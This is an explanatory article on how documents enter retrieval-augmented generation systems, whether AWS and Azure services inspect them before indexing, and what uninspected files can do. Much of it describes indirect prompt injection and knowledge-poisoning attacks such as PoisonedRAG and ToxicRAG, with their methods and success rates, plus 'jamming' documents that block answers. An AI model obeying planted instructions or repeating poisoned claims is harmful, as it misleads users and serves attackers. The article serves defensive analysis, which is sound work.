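# Inspecting documents before indexing in retrieval-augmented generation

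## What happens to a document before a RAG system can retrieve it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from a store of documents. When a user asks a question, software searches the store for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, introduced the technique in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of RAG security by Mu, Hu and colleagues. A language model's training data stops at some date and contains none of a company's private files, and the model sometimes invents plausible answers when it lacks the information. With RAG, a company can supply the missing material without retraining the model.

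A RAG system retrieves documents from its knowledge base. Documents enter the knowledge base through ingestion, an automated process that collects each document, converts it to text, splits it, embeds the pieces and stores them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates this offline work from the online work of answering questions. Ingestion usually happens before anyone asks a question, while retrieval runs again for each one. There is therefore time to inspect a document during ingestion, but nobody yet knows which questions it will be retrieved for.

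Suppose a company that sells household water filters runs a support assistant. Its knowledge base draws on the company's manuals, files that customers upload with support requests, and web pages that a crawler collects from dealers' sites and forums. Such a mix of sources is common. *ESOFinder* (2026), for example, describes an assistant for the European Southern Observatory's documentation that ingests both PDF manuals and web pages. Now suppose a customer attaches a ten-page PDF of installation notes to a complaint, and somewhere in it the notes claim that the filter cartridge lasts three years, while the company's manual gives six months.

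### From file to index

The PDF first passes through a connector, which fetches documents from wherever people keep them. *Turning data into a knowledge base*, in the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists connectors for Google Drive, Microsoft SharePoint and the wiki software Confluence, among others, as well as a web crawler. In the example, the connector monitors the folder where the support desk keeps customers' attachments. Anyone who can put a file in that folder can add text to the knowledge base unless a later step stops it.

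An extractor, also called a parser, then turns the file into text. Microsoft calls this step "document cracking". If a page is only a scanned image, the extractor needs optical character recognition. The later steps use only the extractor's output, which can differ from what the customer saw on the page. A reader may see a neat table where the extractor returns a string of loose numbers, and a file can hold text that no reader sees. Such a difference is an extraction divergence.

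Extractors also save metadata, or information about the text. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* mentions the source address, page number, section title and timestamp, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds authorship. The installation notes may therefore carry a label marking them as a customer's upload. The builder decides whether any later step uses the label.

Next, the system cuts the text into chunks, passages that it will store and retrieve as single units. This step, called chunking, is needed partly because an embedding model can take in only so much text at a time. Builders measure chunks in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), built for regulatory compliance, uses chunks of 500 to 800 tokens. *ESOFinder* allows about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and adds a description of the context to each chunk so that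 the passage makes sense on its own. One AWS service defaults to 300 tokens with a 20% overlap between neighbouring chunks. With those defaults, installation notes of 3,000 words (about 4,000 tokens) would yield around 17 chunks, since each chunk after the first repeats 60 tokens and adds 240.

Choosing a chunk size involves a compromise. Mu and colleagues note that large chunks can bury the central point, while small ones can break up the meaning. Small chunks can also separate a claim from its caveats. If the customer's notes say in one paragraph that the cartridge lasts three years and in the next that this is true only for a garden tap, the system may well retrieve the first paragraph without the second.

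An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work* shows a sentence about Amazon's models converted into a list that begins 0.041, 0.056, −0.018. Nobody could spot a false statement by looking at such a list. It is used only to compare passages, because those with similar meanings should have similar lists.

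The system writes the embedding to an index, along with the chunk's text, its metadata and a pointer to the original file. Many systems keep a second index for keywords, which helps match exact terms such as part numbers. The customer's notes can be retrieved once the entry goes live. The indexing delay is the time between the notes' arrival and that point.

Documents change after that, so the system has to keep its index in sync. According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, the service skips unchanged documents, parses, chunks and embeds changed ones again, ingests new ones, and removes deleted ones from the index. But Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* warns that its indexers detect changed files automatically but do not track deletions, so a deleted file can leave an orphaned entry in the index unless the builder handles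 deletions.

A dealer's page that was harmless when first crawled may make a different claim when the crawler next visits, so the company's approval of the first version is little evidence that the second is safe. The assistant may also still be able to retrieve a bad file after someone deletes it from the support desk's folder.

### From question to prompt

Now another customer asks how often to replace the cartridge. The retriever, the component that searches the index, embeds the question, ranks the chunks by their similarity to it, and takes the top *k*, where *k* is a number that the builder sets. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text *Tᵢ* for a question *Q* as

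S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

Here *f_Q* is the model that embeds questions, *f_T* is the model that embeds stored texts (often the same model), and *Sim* measures the similarity between two lists of numbers. A common choice is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and approaches 1 as the angle between the two arrows shrinks.

Suppose the customer's notes ("the cartridge lasts three years") score 0.86, the manual ("replace the cartridge every six months") 0.84, and a forum thread about dripping taps 0.31. With *k* = 2, the model receives both the true interval and the false one, but with *k* = 1 it receives only the false one. The retriever works as intended in either case, because both passages are about replacing cartridges.

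The formula doesn't account for whether a text is true, who wrote it or what the author intended. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the best candidates more carefully, but it also sorts by relevance to the question. Builders who want authorship to affect the ranking have to add it themselves. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did so by multiplying each similarity score by a reliability weight for the type of source. On a collection of 120 health documents, precision among the first five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. If the filter company gave customer uploads a weight of 0.7 and its own manuals a weight of 1, the false notes' score would drop to 0.60 and the manual would rank above them. The method depends on metadata that identifies the weak sources, and it would do nothing about an error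 in a trusted manual.

A retriever can rank a document that does not answer a question above one that does. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight retrieval models on 250 pairs of documents. One document in each pair contained the answer to a question, surrounded by unrelated sentences. The other mentioned the subject of the question prominently but did not answer it. Depending on the model, the document with the answer ranked higher in 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. When the researchers added a false answer to the other document, the retrievers ranked that document higher in every case, and language models that received it answered less accurately than they did with no document.

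These are worst-case figures, because the researchers built the pairs to combine several weaknesses they had already found in retrievers. The figures do not measure how often a false page outranks a true one in an ordinary company's files, but they do show that a retriever can give a high score to a page with a wrong answer or no answer.

Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found a subtler fault in embedding models. These are built from language models that already encode many facts, and this prior knowledge affects the ranking. The researchers compared sentences that differed only in the answer they gave. In all eight retrievers tested, a sentence's scoring advantage tended to be larger the more strongly the underlying model favoured its answer, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The pattern was weaker (0.13 to 0.30) but still present when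 the sentence with the familiar answer expressed the wrong relation. They used short template sentences, so the size of the effect in real manuals is unknown. A company that changes a well-known specification still has some reason to worry that its retriever will favour pages that give the old one.

In the last step, software combines the retrieved chunks with the customer's question and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and sends everything to the language model. In the first version of the regulatory system described in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, the retrieved text typically ran to between 15,000 and 25,000 tokens, while a customer's question might be about twenty. That version also returned identical passages for identical questions. This makes faults easier to trace, but it also means that a bad chunk retrieved for one customer will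 be retrieved for every customer who asks the same question, until the collection changes.

Some systems match a small chunk of text to the question, then replace it with the larger passage around it. AWS's *How content chunking works for knowledge bases* describes this as an option. A sentence that doesn't resemble any question can therefore enter the prompt because nearby text matched one.

### Instructions and false claims

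Two kinds of attack exploit this process. The first is indirect prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in outside material as an instruction, although neither the user nor the developer gave it. For example, the customer's PDF contains an instruction to recommend a particular repair firm, and the assistant recommends it. The attack works because the model receives instructions and documents in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

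Knowledge poisoning means adding documents to a knowledge base so that the system gives answers an attacker has chosen. For example, a seller of cheap cartridges posts the three-year claim on a forum so that the assistant will repeat it. Zou and colleagues, who call this knowledge corruption, point out that for a poisoned text to work, the retriever must select it for the target question and the model must then give the attacker's answer. They also note that attackers can add texts by editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages that a crawler will collect, or working inside the organisation. The filter company is exposed to the last two, and attackers could also use its upload form.

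Researchers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions or trials in which the system produces the result the attacker wanted. If an attacker targets 50 questions and gets the desired answer to 40, the rate is 80%.

The difference between the attacks matters for detection because an injected instruction is out of place in installation notes, while "The cartridge lasts three years" looks normal there. A check can identify that sentence as false only if it has the correct interval or can compare the sentence with a document that gives it. The customer may also have written it in good faith, so the assistant can give the same wrong answer without any attack.

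### Ingestion review

Ingestion review is any check of a document's content, by software or a person, that can change, hold or reject the document before it becomes retrievable. A check may accept the document as it stands, alter it, quarantine it or reject it. Altering it might mean removing text that no reader can see. Quarantine keeps the document out of the index until a further check or a person decides what to do with it. Software that logs a warning but indexes the file anyway does not perform ingestion review in this sense.

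Builders can place a check at several points, and what it can examine depends on where it sits.

| Position of the check | What it can examine in the example |
|---|---|
| Raw file | The customer's PDF as it arrived, including its layout and any hidden text |
| Extracted text | All 3,000 words in order, without the appearance of the page |
| Chunk | One passage of about 300 tokens, cut off from most of its context |
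| Whole collection | The notes alongside the manual, so that three years and six months can clash |
| Retrieval | The few chunks chosen for one customer's question, just before the model answers |

A filter at retrieval can keep a bad chunk out of a prompt, but it is not part of ingestion review because the document is already in the index.

Several other controls are easy to confuse with content checks. Access permissions determine who may add or view a document, encryption protects it from people without the key, and format validation confirms that its file type and size are supported. Mu and colleagues list access control and encrypted retrieval separately from filtering against adversarial content, and AWS's conditions for a sync cover matters such as connections, file formats, file sizes and the naming of metadata files. The customer's notes would pass all of these controls because they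 are a valid PDF of modest size, came through an authorised upload form, and are encrypted on the company's disks. Permissions do help by limiting who can contribute, but a company can have all of these protections and still have no step in its pipeline that examines what a document means.

A check that examines meaning will make two kinds of mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that a detector flags. If it flags 20 of 1,000 harmless manuals, the rate is 2%. The false negative rate is the share of malicious documents that it misses. If 5 of 50 poisoned pages get through, the rate is 10%. Judging a detector requires both rates, because one that flags every document has a false negative rate of zero but leaves the assistant nothing to retrieve if the company rejects whatever it flags.

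## Do RAG products inspect documents before indexing them?

People often claim that most RAG pipelines index documents without inspecting them. This could mean that a company that keeps a RAG product's default settings gets no check of what its documents contain, or that most companies with a RAG system have no such check anywhere. Product documentation is good evidence about default settings but weaker evidence about what companies do, because a company may scan its files before the RAG product receives them.

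"Inspect" can also mean several different checks. Malware scanning looks for code that could damage or take over a computer. Personal-data detection looks for details such as names and account numbers, and injection detection looks for indirect prompt injections. With human approval, a person decides whether the document is indexed. A company can have any one of these without the others. The filter company's virus scanner would probably pass the customer's installation notes even if they contained an instruction for the assistant to recommend a repair firm, because that instruction is not malicious code.

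Amazon and Microsoft describe their products in detail, and neither lists malware scanning, injection detection or human approval as a standard step when Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases or Azure AI Search ingests a document. Both offer tools for adding checks, and Amazon urges customers who take in outside documents to add some. These two products aren't enough to show what the whole market does, because Google and OpenAI sell competing services and many builders assemble their own pipelines from open-source frameworks such as LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack.

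### An ingestion job at Amazon

Suppose the filter company copies its customers' attachments into Amazon S3, a storage service that Bedrock can read from. *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, a post on AWS's security blog, sets out nine steps for getting them into the knowledge base. A person or program sends a request to start the job. AWS checks that the sender has permission, passes the request to the knowledge base service, and records where the files are and which database will hold the embeddings. The service then reads the files, decrypting them if necessary, and sends chunks of text to an embedding model. It inserts the resulting embeddings into the database, using stored credentials if the database requires them. It also saves checkpoints so that an interrupted job can resume, and keeps a table of chunks to work out what to add, update or delete next time.

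Apart from the limits on format and size, the only check in this account is whether the sender of the request has permission. If the support desk's software has permission to start ingestion jobs, the installation notes go into the index with everything else in the folder. None of the nine steps checks a document for hidden text, instructions to the assistant or false claims.

A successful job doesn't show that a document is safe, either. When a sync finishes, AWS shows a green success banner in its console, and a status request returns "COMPLETE" with statistics on which documents went in. A file that the service could not process should show up there, but a well-formed PDF with the wrong replacement interval counts as a success.

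In the blog post, AWS says the service has built-in controls for "input/output validation", but this isn't evidence that Bedrock screens documents. AWS uses the same phrase in *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation to generative AI RAG techniques*, a security guide for customers. In the section on validation, AWS tells customers to scan files for malware before uploading them to a data source, to filter possible prompt injections out of user uploads, and to detect and redact personal data. This advice would be unnecessary if the service did these things by default. The phrase may refer to checks on the form of requests, or to optional tools.

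### Has the service changed since?

The blog post is probably from before April 2025, judging by its position in AWS's security blog listing. Its example of a capable language model is Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Amazon has since automated much more of the process. A new version of the product became generally available on June 17, 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base is now generally available*, 2026), and Amazon's documentation now recommends it over the older one.

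The managed version automates work that builders used to do themselves. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base*, a customer can pick a data source from a menu, accept the defaults and have a working knowledge base within minutes. A feature called Smart Parsing chooses how to extract text from each type of file. It locates regions of a document and sends them to foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), which extract data and write captions. It also uses these models to work out how the document is organised.

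So an AI model now reads at least part of many documents during ingestion. AWS describes the model's job as extracting the content accurately so that the retriever can find it. If the customer's notes state a three-year interval in a table, a good parser will preserve both. Neither AWS's launch post nor the instructions in its *Sync a data source* mention any search for malware, personal data or injected instructions at this stage. The conditions for ingestion in *Sync a data source* are much the same as for the older version.

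Amazon has also made it easier to ingest documents with nobody present. Customers can now schedule a daily, weekly or monthly sync for every built-in connector, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (September 4, 2026). Previously, they had to start each sync by hand or build their own trigger.

Starting a sync by hand gives a careful employee a chance to look through the folder first, although it isn't itself an inspection. Suppose the filter company schedules a sync for 2 a.m. every day, and an employee reviews new attachments on Mondays at 9 a.m. A file that arrives at noon on Tuesday becomes retrievable early on Wednesday, more than five days before anyone opens it. To prevent this, the company would have to keep new files out of the connector's reach until the employee has approved them.

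### Checks that Amazon's customers can add

Customers can add a check before the knowledge base ingests a file, during ingestion, or when someone asks a question. AWS's blog post recommends filtering before ingestion and gives two designs. In one, software converts each file to an image and reads the text from the image, which removes text that a person could not see. In the other, software looks for encoded or suspicious content and sends doubtful documents to a person. The customer must build either design from separate Amazon services, including storage, small programs that run when a file arrives, and a text classifier.

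In the design with human review, a flagged document could be indexed before the review is finished. Files arrive in one storage folder (Amazon calls it a bucket), and when the classifier finds something undesirable, the workflow stores the document in a second bucket for a person to examine. AWS doesn't mention removing the original from the first bucket. If the knowledge base reads from there, a sync during the review could index the document, and another customer could get the wrong replacement interval from it.

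AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* describes a safer way to handle personal data. A new document first goes into a source folder that the knowledge base never reads. Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service, removes the personal information it finds and puts the redacted copy in a second folder. Amazon Macie, which searches stored files for sensitive data, then checks that copy. If Macie rates what it finds at severity 3 or above, the document goes into a quarantine folder. Otherwise it goes into the folder that the knowledge base reads.

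This fully qualifies as ingestion review. AWS supplies sample code, but an AWS customer has to know the pattern exists and deploy it. The pattern also covers only sensitive data. Comprehend might remove the name and address of the customer who wrote the installation notes, but the claim about the cartridge would go into the index unchanged.

Customers can also run their own code during ingestion. AWS's *Use a custom transformation Lambda function* describes how to do this with Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. The program runs after chunking, and AWS presents it as a way to divide text differently or attach metadata to each chunk. Customers could presumably also use it to drop or rewrite suspicious chunks, because the knowledge base goes on to process the chunks the program returns, but they would have to write the check themselves. The program also receives the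 location of the original file, so the check could take into account the context around a chunk.

When somebody changes a document's metadata, AWS can sometimes update the index without processing the document again, but not if the data source uses the hook for a custom transformation. Suppose the filter company ranks its own manuals above customer uploads, and someone relabels the installation notes as a manual. AWS could add the new label to the index without processing the text again. If the company used the hook, AWS would process the notes again, so the company's check would run again and might catch the change.

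Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's best-known safety feature for this product, works after indexing. It can refuse certain topics and block harmful content in a model's input and output. AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* describes guardrails as a query setting, which the customer creates and then selects when querying the knowledge base. In the pattern for sensitive data, the guardrail checks the user's question before retrieval and the finished answer afterwards. A question about cartridges and the answer "every three years" are both inoffensive, so a filter for harmful content would be unlikely to block either.

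### Azure AI Search

Azure AI Search is a Microsoft search service that companies often use for retrieval in RAG systems. Microsoft says in its transparency note for the product that customers can have data "ingested as-is" or enriched by AI, which means adding modules called skills to the indexing process. The skills Microsoft lists include recognising text in images, identifying the language, extracting key phrases and detecting personal information. None of them detects malware or injected instructions, which is unsurprising because Microsoft says the purpose of enrichment is to make unstructured content easier to search.

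The skill for personal information comes closest to ingestion review. Microsoft's *Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Detection cognitive skill* describes how it extracts personal details from a text and gives the customer the option of masking them. Whether this counts as review depends on whether the builder indexes the masked text in place of the original, so that the document is changed before anyone can retrieve it. A builder could instead store only a list of the names found and index the full text alongside it, which leaves the document unchanged. Microsoft charges for the skill once an indexer processes more than 20 documents a day.

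Customers can also connect skills that run their own code, or use a skill called GenAI Prompt, which sends a document's content and the customer's prompt to a language model. Microsoft suggests it for summaries and similar additions, but the filter company could use it to ask whether the notes contain instructions aimed at an AI system. The company would still have to act on the reply, because a skill that writes "suspicious" in a field of the index doesn't keep the document out. It could set its retriever to skip documents with that entry.

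Microsoft's separate page of security advice for the service concentrates on who can reach the data. It ends with a checklist of 15 main items, on topics such as firewalls, user roles, encryption, logging and compliance certificates. None of the items is a scan of document content. The closest is a preview feature that reads sensitivity labels during indexing and enforces them when somebody searches. A label marking a file as confidential, for example, helps keep it from the wrong reader, but it doesn't help with a false manual that every reader is allowed to see.

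Microsoft (2025) lists several layers of defence against injected instructions, including carefully written system prompts, detection tools, and Spotlighting, a technique that helps a model distinguish its instructions from untrusted text. Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, looks for attacks embedded in sources such as documents, emails and web pages, and Microsoft promotes it as working in real time. These defences protect the model when it receives the text. A builder might be able to run a detector like this on incoming documents, but would have to add this step to the indexing process themselves.

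The table compares the two services on the four kinds of check.

| Check before indexing | Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases | Azure AI Search |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanning | Left to the customer; Amazon recommends scanning files before they reach the data source | Absent from the skills and the checklist that Microsoft publishes |
| Personal-data detection | Left to the customer, with Comprehend and Macie available as separate services | Optional skill, which can mask what it finds |
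| Injection detection | Left to the customer; guardrails are an optional setting for queries | No listed skill; the customer can connect its own code |
| Human approval | Left to the customer, with a sample design in Amazon's blog post | Absent from the skills and the checklist that Microsoft publishes |

Either company might run safety scans that it doesn't document, for instance to protect its own servers from malicious files. But a customer can't rely on an undocumented check, and wouldn't know what it catches or what happens to a file that fails it.

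### Who is responsible for checking?

In *Prompt injection security*, a page of the AWS Bedrock user guide, Amazon takes responsibility for securing its data centres, its networks and Bedrock itself, but explicitly makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection in the applications they build. It compares this to databases, where Amazon provides a secure database and customers must write their software to prevent SQL injection. In that attack, someone types a database command into an ordinary form and the database runs it.

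The comparison explains how Amazon divides the work, but it makes the customer's part sound easier than it is. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, as AWS recommends on the same page. There is no equally reliable way to separate commands from data in a language model, and AWS acknowledges in its blog post that there is "currently no way to completely mitigate" injection attacks.

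Amazon's advice also varies from page to page. Much of the user guide's advice concerns the people who use the application. It tells customers to validate "all user input", test their software, and turn on a step that asks a model whether a user's input is safe. A builder who read only that page might screen every question but never check the documents. The security guide for RAG is more specific about ingestion, with recommendations on malware, injections and personal data. The blog post goes further, advising customers to use only trusted sources where they can and to ask who can edit the material. It also advises filtering outside data carefully if the application can run code or query a database, because a bad document could then cause harm beyond a wrong answer.

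For further measures, AWS refers readers to the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, and to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. Following either is voluntary, and so is following AWS's own recommendations. The product doesn't require a malware scan or an injection filter to run a sync, so the filter company could ignore every recommendation and still get its green banner.

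Other duties, such as those under privacy law or a contract with customers, could require a company to control what its assistant stores and repeats, regardless of its RAG service's settings. These duties are more likely to cover personal data than a wrong figure in a manual.

### From defaults to practice

These defaults support a narrow version of the common claim. If a company points either service at a folder and keeps the default settings, the service will index the documents without any documented check of their meaning or safety. The documentation doesn't show how many companies do this.

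Someone who examined only a company's RAG settings could greatly underestimate or overestimate how much it inspects documents before indexing them. A company that receives customers' attachments by email may already have a mail system that scans them for viruses, so the files are partly checked before they reach the support folder. A bank might redact every document before any RAG software sees it. Another company might deploy Amazon's sample filter and switch it off when it holds up too many files, but leave the design in its security handbook.

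Amazon's staff have seen many customers' systems, and they write in their blog post that customers tend to focus most on direct prompt injection, where an attacker types the malicious text into the application. If that is right, documents probably get less attention than users' questions. But this is the post's only remark about practice, it includes no figures, and a company could worry mainly about its users and still scan every upload.

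Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, which presents a method for finding malicious documents in a knowledge base, write that removing such documents before a system goes into use "remains largely unexplored". They are referring to published defences, most of which, in their account, either train the language model to resist injected instructions or filter the documents retrieved for each question. Their statement is evidence about what researchers have studied, not about what companies do, since a company could scan its documents every day without publishing a paper on it.

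Researchers who propose a new method also have a reason to say that little prior work exists. Jin and colleagues do acknowledge that general-purpose injection detectors could run on stored documents, but they found them of limited use there. They still describe a field whose defenses run mainly when someone asks a question, as guardrails and Prompt Shields do. This similarity makes it plausible that few companies check documents for injections at ingestion, but it doesn't show how many do.

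Measuring how many RAG products inspect documents would require a survey of companies or an audit of working systems, and the wording would matter a great deal. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies scan incoming files for viruses, 25 redact personal data and 5 look for injected instructions. At least 60 could truthfully answer yes to "Do you scan documents before indexing them?" A newspaper could report that most companies inspect their documents, while a security firm could report that 95% of the same companies have no protection against injected instructions. A useful survey would ask about each check separately, and about whether a failed check keeps the document out of the index. It would also disclose who paid for it, since a firm that sells scanners benefits from a high figure for unprotected companies.

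Auditors could search open-source projects for a filtering step between the extractor and the index, and others could easily verify the result. But many public projects are demonstrations that nobody runs with real customers' files, and a company's private version may have checks that its public code lacks. Jin and colleagues also note that the defender can be the provider of a knowledge base as well as the developer who builds a RAG system on it, so a developer's code might contain no filter because the provider had already cleaned the documents.

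## What harm can an uninspected document do?

An uninspected document can give the language model an instruction, state something false, expose private information, or be a poor copy (out of date, duplicated or garbled in conversion). An injected instruction nearly always comes from someone who means to interfere. Falsehoods, leaks and poor copies occur without an attacker, although an attacker can also plant a falsehood or set up a leak.

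| Harm | Example at the filter company | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | A customer's PDF tells the assistant to recommend a certain repair firm | Nearly always |
| False statement | A forum post says that the cartridge lasts three years | No, the writer may simply be wrong |
| Private information | A complaint in the support folder contains the writer's home address | No, but an attacker can cause leaks too |
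| Outdated, duplicated or badly converted text | An old manual gives an interval that the company has since changed | No |

Uninspected documents can leak private information even without an attacker. If a support folder feeds the knowledge base, the assistant may quote one customer's address to the next customer who describes a similar fault. An attacker can also plant a document whose instructions make the model reveal information from other documents. The planted document contains nothing private itself, so a search for personal data would not flag it.

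Duplicates can crowd other passages out of the prompt. Suppose the folder holds five copies of an old manual that gave an interval of twelve months, and one copy of the current manual. If the retriever takes five passages and the old wording scores slightly higher, all five will contain the outdated figure and the current one won't reach the model. Conversion errors can also put wrong figures in the prompt. An extractor that runs two columns of a table together may attach one cartridge's interval to another.

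Accidents like these are probably more common than attacks, since most companies have old files and far fewer have someone trying to mislead their assistant. Attacks are easier to measure, though, because the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer in advance and researchers can count how often the assistant gives it.

### Five texts among millions

Later work on knowledge poisoning usually uses PoisonedRAG, the attack that Zou and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, as a baseline. They tested it on three public question sets, each with its own collection of texts: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5.2 million, also from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million from web pages). They took 100 factual questions from each set, chose a wrong answer to each question, and added five texts per question to the collection. The retriever then passed the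 five best-matching texts to the model.

The test covered eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and five smaller open models from the LLaMA-2 and Vicuna families. When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the attack success rate ranged from 88% to 99% and was above 90% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and collection. GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 93% from HotpotQA and 92% from MS-MARCO.

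Those rates count any reply that contains the wrong answer, even one that mentions it only to reject it. The researchers therefore read the replies to Natural Questions themselves and judged GPT-4's rate to be 92%, slightly below the 97% counted automatically.

Five texts in 2.7 million is only about one in 540,000, but so few can matter because the model reads only the five texts that the retriever selects. On Natural Questions, an average of 96% of those were planted. The true answer was still in the collection, but the retriever rarely passed it to the model. Zou and colleagues also tried the attack on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages. It succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions, so a company can't rely on the size of its knowledge base to protect it from a few bad documents.

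Retrieving more passages helps somewhat. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack with 50 passages per question, so that the five planted ones made up at most a tenth of what the model read. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on Natural Questions, 87% on HotpotQA and 64% on MS-MARCO, compared with the 92%, 98% and 89% that Zou and colleagues recorded with GPT-3.5. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the texts in the collection, so the larger number of passages may not explain the whole drop. The attack still usually succeeded, and it reduced the system's share of correct answers from between 74% and 82% to between 13% and 33%.

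Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that could search several times before answering and decide what to look up next. It also did better, but it still gave the wrong answer to 72%, 58% and 52% of questions from the three sets.

### One document per question

An attacker may have only one chance to add something. The filter company might notice five new uploads about cartridge life in the same week, but a single upload would look like any other attachment. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore introduced CorruptRAG, which adds only one text for each question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents a newer attack of this kind.

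A ToxicRAG document presents the false answer as an update. It acknowledges the previously accepted answer and claims that later events have overturned it. The document is hard to dismiss because true updates have the same form. If the filter company had really redesigned its cartridge, its announcement would also say that the old interval no longer applied.

Lu and colleagues targeted 100 questions from each of the same three question sets and planted one document per question. They attacked four small open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. For comparison, they ran PoisonedRAG with only one text per question.

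| Attack | Planted texts per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, original test with GPT-3.5 | 5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| PoisonedRAG, repeated with 50 passages retrieved | 5 | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one text | 1 | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG loses more than half its effectiveness with only one planted text, and ToxicRAG recovers much of that loss. However, the ToxicRAG figures need a large caveat because Lu and colleagues searched only reduced collections. Their Natural Questions index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted documents, so nearly half of it was poisoned. The planted share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS-MARCO, which had 9,139 genuine passages.

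The attack did worst on MS-MARCO, where the planted documents competed with the most genuine texts. At least one planted document reached the top five for only 66% of MS-MARCO questions, compared with 100% for the other two sets. The questions also differ between sets, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the collection's size. In a separate test on HotpotQA, the researchers increased the number of genuine texts from 1,000 to 100,000, which is still only a fiftieth of the full collection. ToxicRAG's success varied less than that of a version of CorruptRAG.

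The results also vary from run to run. In the main test, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions targets with Llama 3 8B. In a later comparison of retrievers, it succeeded on 71% with what appears to be the same set-up. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the next-best attack, which ranged from 0 to 11 points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that one document can often be enough, but it is weak evidence that ToxicRAG works better than the other attacks.

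A single document can also stop an assistant from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this jamming. When the retriever selects a "blocker" document for a particular question, the system declines to answer, supposedly because it lacks the information or because the answer would be unsafe. A rival of the filter company could use this to keep the assistant from answering questions about cartridges without inserting any false claim, and the company might well blame the model.

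### Three conditions for a real attack

Outside the laboratory, an attacker also has to get the document into the collection before the retriever can select it and the model can believe it. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(in the collection) × P(retrieved, once in) × P(believed, once retrieved)

The PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG experiments set the probability that a malicious document enters the index to 1, because the researchers put the documents in themselves. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time once its document is in the index, but only one attempt in ten gets past a company's controls, its overall success rate would be 9%. Ingestion review works mainly by lowering the probability that a malicious document enters the index.

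The term may already be low, depending on who can write to the collection. It should be close to 0 for a set of manuals that only two employees can edit. It is close to 1 for the filter company's upload form, since anyone can attach a file to a complaint. Wikipedia is in between, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of its articles. Human editors don't always catch false pages quickly. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) mentions the "Zhemao hoaxes", hundreds of invented articles on Russian history that one editor wrote for Chinese Wikipedia and that went unnoticed for over a decade.

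Ordinary processing lowers the second term. Many experiments use short texts that fit whole into a chunk, but a real pipeline may cut a planted passage in two. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on a system that used 128-token chunks and retrieved three per question. On questions about Harry Potter, the best of the earlier attacks succeeded 54% of the time. When the researchers reworded the questions, as real users would, the success of the earlier attacks fell by a further 40% to 50%.

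In an earlier study, Zou and colleagues found a much smaller effect from rewording. Their attack's success rates fell by 6 to 12 percentage points, to 87%, 93% and 79%. They planted five unbroken texts per question, while Hu and colleagues planted one in a document that the system then divided, so the later attack depended more on each planted text.

Neither result should reassure a company much, because Hu and colleagues then built an attack that works despite both obstacles. It succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter questions and lost only 7% when they reworded the questions. They had an interest in showing that older attacks fail where theirs works, but their main point is sound, because a company learns little about newer attacks by seeing one from 2024 fail against its assistant.

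The third term depends on the model and what it already knows. The attack by Hu and colleagues succeeded 86% to 92% of the time across a range of models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025, so a larger model gave little protection at that time. Most of the models in these studies are older or much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

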